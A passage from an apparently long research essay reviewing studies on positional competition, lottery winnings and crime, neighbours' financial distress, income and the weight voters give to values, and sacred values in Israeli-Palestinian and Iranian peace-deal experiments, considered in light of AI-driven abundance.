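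Frank proposes taxing competitive spending, as governments charge factories for pollution. In the contest with ten rivals, if the government charged one unit of tax for each unit spent on competing, each rival would spend 4.5 on the contest and pay 4.5 in tax. Everyone's chance of winning would stay the same, total waste would fall from 90 to 45, and the government would have 45 to spend on something useful.

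Kashdan and Klein (2006), in *Assume the Positional*, accept that positional scarcity is real but think Frank overstates the case for taxing positional consumption. They argue that other mechanisms already limit the waste, and that his tax works only if leisure and government activity are much less positional than what he wants to tax. The survey evidence on holidays supports Frank about leisure. Their doubt about government is harder to dismiss, because there is only one top office and a larger budget makes that office more valuable to win.

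The case for a tax is stronger for land, because a tax cannot reduce its supply. If the government divides the revenue equally, people without land receive part of the rising rent. This is one reason Altman's proposal to tax land suits this problem better than free goods would.

### When rivals turn to politics or violence

Most of this rivalry is expensive but peaceful. A family that loses the bidding for a house buys one in another suburb. The winner had to buy the house rather than take it, because the courts would have protected its owner.

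Competition for scarce goods becomes political when people can change the rules. Homeowners can vote against new building, which keeps supply fixed and their property valuable, and people who are shut out can vote to tax homeowners. Clark and Senik found that workers who cared more about comparing incomes also wanted more redistribution. This is close to the struggle over shares that Hirsch described, and elections can contain it.

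Competition for rank makes violence more tempting because the person in second place moves up if the leader falls. In the contest model, rivals can only spend on their own chances, but real rivals can also ruin each other. Rob Henderson argues in *Some Status Games Are Worth Playing* that competing over material goods is far from the most malignant kind of contest. He would rather see ambitious people want an expensive car than win esteem by policing what others think. The car does the neighbours little harm, while gaining rank by punishing others requires people to punish.

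In medieval San Gimignano, in Tuscany, leading families built about eighty towers to display their wealth and power. Some of these families also fought over who would govern the town. A taller tower hurt a rival's pride, but control of an Italian town could let the winners exile the losers. Government office is scarce because there are few posts and only some can rank highest. Whoever holds office can also decide how all the other contests are run. Losing it can be dangerous as well as humiliating, so each side has reason to strike first. A similar logic can apply to states competing for standing.

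Some AI assets may resemble political office more than land. In one of Song's simulations, the income from owning a fixed stock of computing hardware falls from 64 to almost nothing as the technology improves, because each machine does much more work. In another, computing capacity still limits how much the economy can produce, and the income rises from about 446 to 607. But Song notes that owners may have political influence, access to data and the power to exclude others even when the hardware earns nothing. Someone who wants power would then have a reason to seize the hardware even if its market value were low.

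None of these surveys or models measures violence, so they can't show how often status rivalry leads to it. But they do suggest a gap in the reasoning about a commander whose pay no longer attracts recruits, because he could still offer them rank. A machine at home could not give them a uniform, a title and people to command. He can offer only so much rank, though, because being a captain means less as he appoints more of them.

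## Lottery winners, their crimes and their neighbours

A lottery is a natural experiment on wealth. One player wins $500,000 while another, who bought the same kind of ticket on the same day, wins almost nothing. If big winners later behave differently from other players who had the same chances, the money is very probably the reason, rather than schooling, health or family background.

Crime rates differ widely between rich and poor. *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Isen and colleagues, 2025) reports that American men in the poorest tenth are 60 times as likely to receive a prison sentence over five years as men in the richest tenth. In Sweden, which has much less inequality and a generous welfare state, men in the poorest tenth are still 20 times as likely.

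Many sociologists explain the gap in crime between rich and poor by the anger and resentment that come from lacking money. Economists are less sure that money alone would close it. A rich person has more to lose by going to prison, but may also be more willing to take risks and can afford more illegal drugs.

### Crime among the winners

The five economists matched lottery players in both countries to official records of convictions or imprisonment. In Sweden they had about 280,000 players from four lotteries, and they compared only people who had the same chance of each prize. In one scratch-card game, for example, winners went on a morning television show and drew a second ticket worth between about $7,000 and $744,000. Buying more cards improved a player's chance of reaching the studio but didn't affect the second draw, so those who drew small prizes are a fair comparison for those who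 drew large ones. The economists also published their analysis plan before linking the lottery data to the convictions, which left them less room to pick a striking result.

The American design is weaker. Tax records show who won and how much, but not which tickets people bought, and people who play for jackpots may differ from people who play for small prizes. Cesarini and colleagues therefore measured the difference in imprisonment rates between big and small winners of 2011 to 2014, then subtracted the same difference among people who would not win until eight years later. This works only if big winners differed from small winners in the same way in both groups. But the sample is much larger, with more than a million winners in the first group alone.

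The table gives the results over the seven years after a win, in percentage points unless marked otherwise. The "largest fall" is the biggest reduction consistent with the data at 95% confidence.

| | Sweden: any conviction | United States: prison |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 3.77% | 1.15% |
| Effect of winning $100,000 | +0.19 (not significant) | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Largest fall from winning $100,000 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
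| Difference in risk between people whose incomes differ by 10% | −0.30 to −0.39 | −0.09 to −0.10 |
| Effect of 10% more income, estimated from lotteries | +0.15 | +0.03 |
| Largest fall from 10% more income | 0.08 | 0.04 |

To fill in the last two rows, the economists treated each prize as if the winner spent it over 20 years, which turns $100,000 into about $6,000 a year. If money explained the whole gap in convictions between richer and poorer Swedes, 10% more income would cut the risk of conviction by at least 0.30 points. The lottery results rule out a fall even a third that large.

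The prizes did change people's lives. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini found in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* that large-prize winners in Sweden were still more satisfied with life over a decade later. Among the poorest tenth of Swedish players, who seemed most likely to need the money, convictions rose after a win rather than falling, although this result comes from an exploratory analysis of a small group. By another estimate, the risk of becoming a suspect in Sweden fell by 0.26 points after a win, but this too could easily be chance.

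The evidence on violence is weaker. In Sweden, a $100,000 win raised the estimated risk of a conviction for violent crime by 0.019 percentage points, against an average of 0.637%, but the margin of error includes a fall of about 0.13 points, or a fifth of the average. The category also combines murder and assault with threats, defamation, sexual assault and illegal possession of weapons, so the estimate does not isolate any effect on killing. It excludes robbery, which is counted as a crime for economic gain, and arson, rioting and incitement, which are counted as "other". The American records do not show which crimes people were imprisoned for.

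Nearly two thirds of the Swedish sample were 50 or older when they played, which also limits the findings. The results are good evidence that a windfall does little to stop ordinary middle-aged people from breaking the law, but we can't infer much from them about violent young men. Terrorism is far too rare for such a study to detect any change in it.

### When losing money leads to crime

Cesarini and colleagues also review several studies which found that money does reduce crime. In the United States, young people who lost a disability benefit worth only about $2,200 a year when they turned 18 became about 6 percentage points more likely to have a conviction by 38. When Denmark cut financial aid to refugees, property crime among them rose. In a Native American community that shared out casino profits, an extra $4,000 a year for four years made children about 18 percentage points less likely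 to have committed a minor crime by 21. That estimate has a very wide margin of error, and the payments had no detectable effect on moderately serious crime. Emergency cash in Chicago reduced arrests for violent crime but increased arrests for property crime.

These groups were mostly poorer than the lottery players, but Cesarini and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference. They found no protective effect among their own poorest or most crime-prone players, and some studies of former prisoners and welfare recipients also found none. They think the conditions attached to the money matter more. Lottery winners keep their prize whatever they do, but Americans can lose a disability benefit by committing a serious crime, which gives recipients a reason not to commit one. The Danish cut also weakened refugees' incentive to take part in integration programmes.

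This explanation fits the model of recruitment to armed groups, in which a dividend deters fighting only if fighters forfeit it. If it is right, an unconditional income from AI would prevent less crime than the benefit studies suggest. But the disability study also followed people who lost money they had been living on, whereas lottery players only gained, so the lotteries can't be used to test the effect of a loss. Losing the rent money may push someone into theft even if a bonus of the same size would not have kept them out of it. If so, interrupting payments in an abundant society would raise crime more than increasing them would lower it.

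### Winners at the ballot box

Winning the lottery changes people's political views on policies that affect their new interests. Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues surveyed 3,362 Swedish players 5 to 22 years after the draw for *Pocketbook Politics* (2024). Winners of large prizes were more opposed to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance, by about as much as the usual gap between richer and poorer Swedes would predict. An earlier lottery study also found that big winners turned against estate taxes.

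The money made little difference to most other matters. Brännlund and colleagues found no evidence that it changed moral values, the belief that hard work brings success, or attitudes to immigration, globalisation or the environment, though their estimates as a whole pointed slightly to the political right. Official records showed that winners were no more likely to vote or run for office. The estimated effect of another $100,000 was a 0.064 percentage point drop in the chance of becoming a candidate, which was not statistically significant.

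People tend to form their political values in adolescence, so a prize in middle age may come too late to change them. Still, the survey shows no sign that adults who become richer lose interest in the disputes that divided them before. They also gain a stronger interest in the dispute over who should pay tax on what they now own.

### The people next door

A lottery win also changes the relative position of the winner's neighbours. Their incomes stay the same, but someone on their street is suddenly much richer. Researchers can therefore study the effects of falling behind separately from those of being poor, which surveys about positional goods could not do.

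*Peers' Income and Financial Distress* (Agarwal, Mikhed and Scholnick, 2018) studied 7,377 lottery wins in one Canadian province. Canadian postcodes have a median of 13 households, so the economists could count bankruptcies among the winner's closest neighbours. A win equal to a typical annual income, about C$29,000, raised the neighbours' bankruptcies by 6.6% in the year of the win and the next two. A win of C$100,000 raised them by 11%. Bankruptcies did not rise before the win, or significantly in the surrounding area of about 200 households.

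The neighbours seem to have tried to keep up. The larger the prize, the more valuable the houses and cars that bankrupt neighbours owned, while the value of their furniture, which few people see from the street, did not change. They also held more risky investments. Borrowing rose across the postcode, although the credit records used to measure it include the winner.

The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. When Agarwal and colleagues look at each year separately, they find a significant rise only in the third year after the win. Their earlier draft, *Does inequality cause financial distress?* (2016), put the effect at 2.4% for every C$1,000, which would imply far more damage from a large prize than their later estimates do.

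People can spend more to keep up with their neighbours without being unhappy. The Dutch Postcode Lottery picks a postcode each week and gives cash and a new BMW to everyone there who bought a ticket. Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2008), in *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock*, found that neighbours' winnings affected people's spending on cars and on the outsides of their houses, but had not made them less happy six months later.

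Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, matched Americans' reports of their own well-being to average local earnings and found a gloomier result. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. The data follow the same people over time, which strengthens the evidence, but their neighbours weren't randomly assigned, as the winnings in the Dutch lottery were. Both findings could still be right, because living near a lottery winner for six months may hurt less than living among higher earners for years.

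None of these studies recorded violence. The neighbours of lottery winners mostly harmed themselves, by taking on debts they could not pay.

### Killings that begin with an insult

Some people kill over rank, often when little of it is at stake. In *Competitiveness, risk taking, and violence*, the psychologists Wilson and Daly examined homicides in Detroit in 1972. They argue from evolutionary theory that some men in the human past had many children and others had none, so natural selection favoured men who would take risks to avoid having none. The theory predicts that dangerous rivalry should be most common among young men, especially those with poor prospects.

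The Detroit killings broadly fit this pattern. Both killers and victims were mostly young men, and many of the cases were arguments in which neither side would back down. In *Inside the Mind of an Angry Young Man*, a short review of this research, Khan adds that such conflicts escalate when other men are watching. A man who could ignore an insult in private may lose standing if he ignores it in front of friends.

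Wilson and Daly later compared Detroit with Chicago, Canada, and England and Wales, counting only killings of unrelated people of the killer's own sex. The pattern by age and sex was almost identical in all four places, but the rates differed. England and Wales had 3.7 such killings per million people a year, and Detroit had 216.3, about 58 times as many.

Rivalry among young men may be universal, but how often it ends in death depends on where they live. Average wealth doesn't explain this difference well, since the United States was richer than Britain. Guns, policing, local poverty and local custom could all contribute, but a comparison of four places can't separate their effects.

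The main rival to the evolutionary account explains these fights by custom. In 1967 the criminologists Marvin Wolfgang and Franco Ferracuti argued that some groups, particularly of poorer men, expect a man to answer a shove or a mild slur with his fists, and think less of him if he doesn't. On this view men fight because their friends would punish them for walking away, whatever natural selection favoured. Evidence on marriage also complicates the evolutionary account. Married and unmarried men killed at different rates, but young men stood out even when Wilson and Daly looked at the two groups separately, so marriage doesn't remove whatever makes young men dangerous. The motive isn't always clear either, since two men who fight over a spilled drink may already have been arguing about a debt.

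Abundance could reduce violence over status if scarcity produced it. Chicago Policy Review's *Live Fast, Die Young, Defend Your Status* (2014) describes research on codes of honour, which require people to answer threats to their status with force. Displays of strength may have helped people survive where resources were scarce and lives were short. Today a harsh childhood can trigger the same behaviour in places where it only does harm. If that is right, people would need money early in life for it to reduce this violence, and a lottery win at 55 wouldn't test whether abundance has that effect.

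In Cesarini and colleagues' Swedish data, each $100,000 that a parent won in the lottery was associated with a fall of 0.38 percentage points in the child's risk of a conviction for violence, from an average of 2.88%. This reduction of about 13% is not statistically significant, and the evidence is weaker still after adjusting for the five kinds of crime tested. In the larger American sample, parents' winnings had no detectable effect on whether their children went to prison, and the data rule out a reduction of more than about 5%. It is still reasonable to think that a comfortable childhood prevents violence, but research has not yet shown that extra money for parents does.

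### If the whole street won

A lottery winner becomes richer both in absolute terms and relative to the neighbours. If everyone became richer at once, people would gain only in absolute terms. Winners' crimes did not fall noticeably even with both gains, which weakens the case that general abundance would reduce crime by making individuals richer.

General abundance would also change a winner's surroundings, which a lottery prize does not. A winner in a rough district still has the same neighbours, drug market and friends to impress. If everyone there had enough, there might be fewer thieves to guard against and less reason to carry a weapon. A study that compares one player with another can't detect such changes, because they would affect both.

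When one of thirteen households on a Canadian street wins C$100,000, the other twelve become poorer relative to it. If all thirteen won that amount, most of the pressure to buy a better car would disappear. The neighbours' bankruptcies therefore support Frank's warning about unequal gains, but they would be a bad forecast of a world in which AI enriched everyone by the same amount. Even the damage from unequal gains might depend on whether richer and poorer households lived close together, since the Canadian effect faded within a few blocks.

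However, if everyone gained equally, their ranks would stay the same, and two young men trading insults in front of their friends would have the same reputations to defend.

The casino payments are the closest to a test of abundance for everyone, because they went to a whole community rather than a few winners. Minor crime among young people fell, with no detectable change in more serious crime. But $4,000 a year is far from abundance. The casino may also have given parents better jobs, which an AI-run economy probably would not.

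## How voters weigh values against money as they grow richer

Winning a large lottery prize had no clear effect on Swedes' moral values. But people can give the same values more or less weight when they vote, and some researchers think they give them more weight as they grow richer. If so, abundance would lead voters to argue less about wages and more about abortion, immigration and free speech.

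### From Maslow to postmaterialism

The idea goes back to the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who proposed in 1943 that human needs form a hierarchy. People attend first to food and safety, and turn to belonging and esteem once those are secure. In 1971 the political scientist Ronald Inglehart applied similar reasoning to generations. He argued that people who grew up in the prosperity after the Second World War cared less than their elders about economic and physical security, and more about free speech and having a say in decisions. He later called these priorities postmaterialist.

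In *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, Inglehart (2008) checked his prediction against 35 years of surveys. In 1970, surveys in six West European countries had asked people to choose between materialist goals, such as fighting rising prices, and postmaterialist ones, such as protecting freedom of speech. Materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over, but postmaterialists were slightly ahead among those under 25. Later surveys show that the young did not become more materialist as they aged. By 2006, postmaterialists slightly outnumbered materialists in Western Europe and outnumbered them two to one in the United States.

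In this theory, people's values depend on whether they feel secure, and that security comes from the welfare state as well as from income. The shift stalled among Europeans born after 1965, even though their economies kept growing. Inglehart blamed rising inequality, welfare cuts and high youth unemployment.

He also expected political conflict to move from class to ways of life. He noted that voters in the 2000 and 2004 American presidential elections divided much more sharply over issues such as abortion and same-sex marriage than by class. But some disputes over values became more one-sided as generations changed. In five West European countries, the share of people who said homosexuality was never justifiable fell from 44% in 1981 to 21% in 2006.

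### How 1,198 Americans divided 100 points

Enke, Polborn and Wu (2025) make a narrower claim than Inglehart in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*. Economists call something a luxury good if people spend a growing share of their income on it as they get richer. Enke, Polborn and Wu think that voters similarly give their values, whether liberal or conservative, more weight relative to money as they get richer. They claim that poor people have more pressing reasons to vote for their financial interests, not that they hold weaker values.

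To test this, Enke and colleagues surveyed 1,198 Americans online, about 500 from each main party and 200 independents. Respondents gave their opinions on five economic issues, such as health care and the minimum wage, and five social ones, such as abortion and immigration. They then divided 100 points among the ten issues by how much each would affect their choice of candidate.

People with household incomes below $10,000 gave each social issue about 8.4 points, and people with at least $150,000 gave each about 9.5, or 13% more. The total for all five social issues rose with income from 42 points to about 47, so even the richest group gave more than half its points to economic issues.

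Income also did little to predict how any one person would divide the points. The gap between the least and most religious respondents was nearly three times as large as the gap between the poorest and richest. Richer people gave more weight to immigration and free speech, but less to LGBTQ rights. They also gave more weight to taxes on rich households, which does not suggest that they had stopped caring about money. Enke and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from single issues, because a point given to one has to come from another.

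The survey compares different people at one moment, so it can't show that a higher income causes anyone to weigh values more heavily. It also can't separate the effect of being rich from the effect of being richer than others.

### What a pay rise does to one vote

The model behind the survey assumes that absolute income matters. Each voter has an ideal economic policy, which depends mainly on how their income compares with the average, and an ideal social policy, which depends on their values. They judge each party by a weighted average of the two:

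overall appeal = (1 − w) × economic appeal + w × social appeal

The weight on values, w, rises with absolute income.

A hypothetical shop worker earns $9,000 a year and opposes abortion. One party's economic policy, taxing the rich to pay for better services, is worth 80 to him. The other party's social policy, restricting abortion, is worth 100. If everyone's income rose about seventeenfold, he would earn $150,000 but still be poor compared with everyone else, so both policies would be worth as much to him as before. The table uses the weights that the poorest and richest people gave in the survey.

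| The worker's income | Appeal of the party that taxes the rich | Appeal of the party that restricts abortion |
|---|---|---|
| $9,000 | 58% × 80 = 46.4 | 42% × 100 = 42.0 |
| $150,000 | 52.5% × 80 = 42.0 | 47.5% × 100 = 47.5 |

He switches to the party that shares his values, although the other party would still do more for his income. But he was close to undecided before the rise. With these weights, the rise changes the votes only of people whose economic stake is between about 72% and 90% of their stake in social policy.

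### Rich liberals and poor conservatives

In *What's the Matter with Kansas?*, Thomas Frank puzzled over working-class conservatives who vote Republican against their economic interests. The model predicts that rich liberals should vote against their own economic interests more often than these conservatives do, because they can better afford to. Enke and colleagues tested this on American election surveys from 1988 to 2020 and on a separate survey covering the 2016 election. They compared the richest third of voters with the poorest third, and the most morally liberal third with the most conservative.

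In both sources, rich moral liberals were more than 20 percentage points more likely to vote Democratic than poor moral conservatives were to vote Republican. The difference remained after adjusting for the Democrats' larger overall share of the vote. Among the most liberal quarter of voters in the 2016 survey, richer people were slightly less likely to vote Republican than poorer ones.

These results are also correlations, and they use a rough measure of economic interest. The researchers assume that anyone in the top third gains from Republican policy, but a well-paid hospital doctor may do better when the government spends more on health care. Still, the results are good evidence against the common belief that values sway mainly the poor.

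### When people lose ground

A rival account holds that economic loss intensifies cultural conflict. Inglehart himself accepted much of it. In a 2017 talk, he described an "authoritarian reflex" in which insecure people rally behind strong leaders, demand conformity and reject outsiders.

The best American evidence comes from the rise in imports from China after 2000, which destroyed manufacturing jobs in some places and had little effect in others. *Importing Political Polarization* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) compared areas by how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. It used only the import growth caused by changes in China, to keep shifts in American demand from distorting the results.

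In the harder-hit areas, the conservative channel Fox News gained viewers, and campaign donations grew from the left and the right but not from moderates. Mostly white counties became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, mostly minority counties became more likely to elect liberal Democrats, and moderate Democrats lost in both.

Autor and colleagues call this evidence "strong though not definitive". They suggest that people who lose out may identify more with their ethnic group, and that politicians then exploit the division. The same voters may instead be competing for public money, since lost jobs reduce local tax revenue and increase demand for benefits. The study can't fully separate the two explanations.

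Sweden, with its generous welfare state, is closer to abundance. From 2006 a centre-right government cut taxes for people in work and reduced benefits for those out of work. The 2008 financial crisis then made many routine jobs less secure. The Sweden Democrats, a radical-right party opposed to immigration, rose from 2.9% of the national vote in 2006 to 12.9% in 2014.

*Economic Losers and Political Winners* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2019) found that the party did better where more people had lost out from the reforms and the crisis. After the reforms, its support rose sharply among voters who already held strong views against immigration. The losses seem to have made those views matter more to how people voted, although these findings too are correlations. Many of those who lost out had not become destitute, but their incomes had stagnated while those of people with steady jobs kept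 growing.

Money was probably not the only factor in Sweden. The published version of the study, *Economic and Social Outsiders but Political Insiders*, puts equal emphasis on social isolation. Stockholm University's *Society's "outsiders" overrepresented among the Sweden Democrats' politicians* reports that the party's politicians were more likely than others to live alone. The researchers found little or no evidence that living among more immigrants drew voters to the party.

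In *Economic Distress and Support for Radical Right Parties*, the political scientist Sirus Dehdari estimates that each layoff notice given to a low-skilled Swedish-born worker added between 0.17 and 0.45 votes for the Sweden Democrats. The link was stronger where many low-skilled immigrants lived, which suggests that some voters feared competition for jobs. In such places, votes about immigration, which the American survey counts as a social issue, may be partly about wages.

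### The same opinions with more weight

*Decomposing the Rise of the Populist Radical Right* (Danieli, Gidron and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same pattern across Europe. It combined party manifestos with surveys of about 60,000 people in 22 countries to estimate how much of the radical right's growth between 2005 and 2020 came from each of several changes. Changes in voters' priorities accounted for 43.5% of the growth, changes in their opinions and demographics for 6.1%, and changes in the parties' own positions for 1%. The rest was unexplained, mostly because of new parties.

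This fits the idea that voters can give their values more weight without changing their opinions. But the voters who came to care more about conservative cultural positions were mainly older men without degrees or union membership, not the well-off people the luxury-good account predicts.

Both accounts could be partly right because they compare different things. The American survey measured how well off people were, and the studies of trade and layoffs measured what happened when people became worse off. Someone who has been poor for years may vote based on the price of food, while someone who has just lost a good job may look for a group to blame.

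The European result also matters for persuasion by AI, because a campaign could exploit hostility to immigrants without changing anyone's mind about immigration. It could find people who already opposed immigration and keep the subject in front of them, which material abundance would not make any harder.

### Disagreement, hostility and violence

Two people disagree when they want different laws. They are hostile when they dislike or fear each other, or want to exclude each other. Very few hostile people go on to commit violence.

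Enke and colleagues measured only how much disagreements affect votes. A respondent who gave 30 points to abortion may get along well with a neighbour who gave 30 points to the opposite view. Voters in the model also weigh values against money and may give up one for the other, whereas someone with a sacred value refuses the trade.

The limited evidence on hostility favours the insecurity account. In Inglehart's international surveys, societies that put survival first were much more likely to reject foreigners, gay people and people with AIDS as neighbours. But these are averages for whole countries, which differ in religion, law and history as well as in security.

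None of these studies measured violence, and political attacks are too rare for surveys like these to capture. We can learn almost nothing about the few people who carry out such attacks from a small change in what the average voter cares about.

### Two forecasts for abundance

If values are a luxury good, abundance should make politics more about values, but perhaps only slightly. In the American survey, voters with ten times the income gave about four more of their 100 points to social issues rather than economic ones. If the same pattern held at far higher incomes, the average voter would divide the points about evenly between the two after a tenfold rise in income.

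Abundance could have a larger effect by settling some economic issues. Health care was the most important issue in the survey, with 15.4 points on average. If it became free and plentiful, and voters spread its points proportionally over the other nine issues, social issues would rise from 45 points to 53. Parties might then move further apart on social questions to keep their supporters, as Enke, Polborn and Wu predicted in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Polarization* (2022). That would increase disagreement, but its effect on violence is unclear.

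The insecurity account is more hopeful, provided people feel secure. Workers who didn't need a wage would have little reason to fear that immigrants would take their jobs, but they might also meet fewer immigrants. In Equitable Growth's *Understanding the role of immigration and economic factors in boosting support* (2025), Dehdari describes Swedish research in which working alongside immigrants of similar skill reduced support for anti-immigration parties in small workplaces but increased opposition to immigration in large ones. An economy without jobs would remove both effects of workplace contact.

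Much also depends on how evenly the gains are spread. Inglehart argued in his later book *Cultural Evolution* that rich countries had turned towards authoritarian politics largely because of rising inequality rather than scarcity, since their resources were abundant and growing. With Pippa Norris, he warned in *Trump and the Populist Authoritarian Parties* that an economy built on AI would tend to be winner-takes-all, and that this could undermine democracy and openness to other cultures unless governments counteracted it.

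A guaranteed income would remove the fear of going hungry, but it might not remove resentment at falling behind. The Swedish evidence can't show which mattered more, because the people who fell behind also became less secure. A guarantee that people trusted would calm much of this conflict if the cause was mainly fear, but if it was mainly resentment, an AI economy could still produce voters like those who turned to the Sweden Democrats, even while feeding everyone.

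## Peace offers with money attached: Israelis and Palestinians

Many voters weigh their values against money, but people who hold a sacred value refuse to trade it at any price. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", so that comparing it with money is itself an offence. Sacred values need not be religious. The paper's examples include racial equality and, for radical libertarians, individual autonomy. Most people with sacred values never hurt anyone, but ideological fanatics also divide people into good and evil and are ready to use any means.

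### Forbidden trades, and whether people mean it

The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls the exchange of a sacred value for money a taboo trade-off. *Attending to Moral Values*, a review by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people read about a hospital administrator who could save either a boy's life or $1 million for the hospital. They disliked him if he chose the money, and more so if he took a long time to decide. When he had to choose between the lives of two boys, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off, they judged him more kindly and preferred him to take his time.

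Tetlock doubts that most sacred values are as absolute as people claim. The 2000 paper already warned that people's choices may contradict what they profess. In a later experiment, he told people who firmly opposed a market in human organs that sales would be allowed only to save lives, and that the poor would get help to buy organs and protection from having to sell their own. About 40% dropped their opposition. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) concludes that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as routine or tragic. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) adds that deference to such values has to decline as the stakes rise, because nobody can commit unlimited resources to every sacred cause.

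That last argument depends on scarcity. If treatment cost almost nothing, the hospital administrator would simply save the boy. Abundance would remove many such taboo trade-offs, but it would not resolve a dispute between two peoples who claim the same city. It might even make them more stubborn, since people who can hold out longer have less reason to compromise.

### Six peace deals, each in three forms

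The best-known test of sacred values in a real conflict is *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), by Ginges, Atran and colleagues. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or its smaller ally, Islamic Jihad. Many settlers would lose their homes if a Palestinian state were created. Many refugees claim a right to return to homes in what is now Israel.

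Everyone in the experiments opposed the compromises on offer. Some, whom the researchers call moral absolutists, also said that no benefit to their people could ever justify the trade. They made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees.

The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one of the settlers' deals, Israel would "give up 99% of Judea and Samaria", the Israeli name for the West Bank, and would admit no refugees. Two states would live side by side. A third of the settlers read only these terms. Another third also read that the United States would pay Israel "1 billion dollars a year for 100 years". Instead of the payment, the rest read that Palestinians would "give up any claims to their right of return". This concession was symbolic, since the basic terms already kept refugees out of Israel.

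The other five deals followed the same plan.

| Who read it | The compromise | Added material benefit | Symbolic concession by the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Recognise the right of return as historically legitimate, without admitting refugees | A life of peace and prosperity | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
| Refugees | Give up the right of return | $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
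| Refugees | Recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and settle only in Palestine | A life of peace and prosperity | Israel recognises the right of return as historically legitimate |
| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year per family for 10 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

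The material benefit made settlers and students who were not absolutists less angry and less supportive of violent opposition. It made absolutists in all three groups angrier and more supportive of violence, even when the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, which is close to what AI developers promise.

Absolutists reacted with less hostility when the deal included symbolic concessions. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell to a quarter of their level under the bare deal. If one settler in five felt that way about the bare deal, about one in seventeen would with the concessions added. The odds that a refugee would feel joy at news of a suicide attack fell by nearly half, and so did the odds of intense anger and disgust among students. The concessions did not make people noticeably more confident that the deal would succeed, so they seem to have mattered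 for their own sake.

### How far to trust the answers

The deals were hypothetical, so respondents faced no consequences for answering angrily. The measure of support for violence is also indirect, because respondents estimated how readily their own side would turn to violence.

Scott Atran, an anthropologist who worked on the experiments, defends them in *What Sustains Wars* (2025). Shortly before Israel removed its settlers from Gaza in 2005, his team showed settlers the compensation the government was actually offering, and they became more willing to use violence against the government. But most resistance to the evacuation that August was unarmed, and the civil war some Israelis feared did not follow. Two Israeli gunmen who opposed the withdrawal did kill eight Arabs that month. Surveys like these are therefore a poor guide to how many people will act violently, but even a few people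 can carry out deadly attacks.

The statistical evidence is stronger for money than for symbolic concessions. Ginges and colleagues mostly used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance when an effect is in the predicted direction. Their results on money would still be significant under two-tailed tests. The average fall in settlers' support for violence after a symbolic concession was not clearly significant even under a one-tailed test (p ≈ 0.06). The groups were also fairly small. Dividing the absolutist settlers among the three forms of the deal leaves about 90 for each, and there were too few non-absolutist refugees for a useful comparison.

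The deals were randomly assigned but absolutism was not, so absolutists may also have been more religious or more suspicious of the United States than other participants. Either difference could explain why the money offended them.

The sums were modest too. A billion dollars a year was about $140 per Israeli at the time, so the experiment didn't test how people would react to an offer that would transform their lives. The promise of prosperity was larger but vague, and people who distrusted the other side had good reason to doubt it.

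Palestinian opinion also looks less absolute in some polls than in others. In a 2011 survey of Palestinians aged 12 to 18, 84% said their people should not even think about giving up the right of return, whatever the benefits. But Prospect magazine cites a 2018 poll in which two thirds of people in Gaza said they would give it up for a sovereign state. The age groups, dates and questions differed, but a gap this large suggests many people who call the right non-negotiable would negotiate in some circumstances, as Tetlock's work predicts.

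### The same test in Iran

*Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar experiment that several of the same researchers ran with 1,997 Iranians. An earlier study of 75 Iranians, described in Scientific American's *A Taboo Exchange*, found that adding a $40 billion payment to a disarmament deal made it less acceptable to people who considered the nuclear programme sacred.

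In the larger study, Iranian participants read about a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear energy programmes. Some also read that the United Nations would pay Iran $40 billion, and others that it would impose new sanctions if Iran refused. About 14% considered Iran's programme sacred. Among them, adding money or threats reduced approval of the deal and increased the anger they expected from other Iranians. Controlling for whether participants thought the deal was a trick did not change the results, which is evidence against suspicion as the explanation.

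A parallel experiment on nuclear weapons found no such backfire, but it included only 75 people who considered the weapons programme sacred, so it could easily have missed one. The study also doesn't clearly show that money alone backfires, because Dehghani and colleagues combined the money and sanctions groups after finding no significant difference between them. The participants were volunteers recruited online. Most were men with degrees, and more than 40% lived outside Iran. Independent teams would need to repeat the work before anyone could reliably estimate the size of the effect.

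Iran's government was more willing to bargain than these results might suggest. In 2015 it accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. But the deal let it keep the programme and go on enriching uranium on its own soil, so it did not have to give up what the absolutists in the survey held sacred. Material incentives may work well for persuading people to limit how they pursue a sacred value, even if they can't persuade people to abandon it.

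### Who apologises first

Symbolic concessions cost no money, but they are hard to make because what placates one side offends the other. Recognising the right of return as legitimate calmed refugees, but settlers considered it a taboo compromise.

Leaders told the researchers much the same in 2006. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, wanted Israel to apologise for the Palestinians' "tragedy in 1948" before negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, wanted Hamas to recognise Israel as a Jewish state first. A mediator could arrange for both sides to speak at once, but each leader would still have to survive the anger at home. Abundance doesn't help much with this, because lack of money never kept Israel from apologising or Hamas from recognising Israel.

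### When money helped

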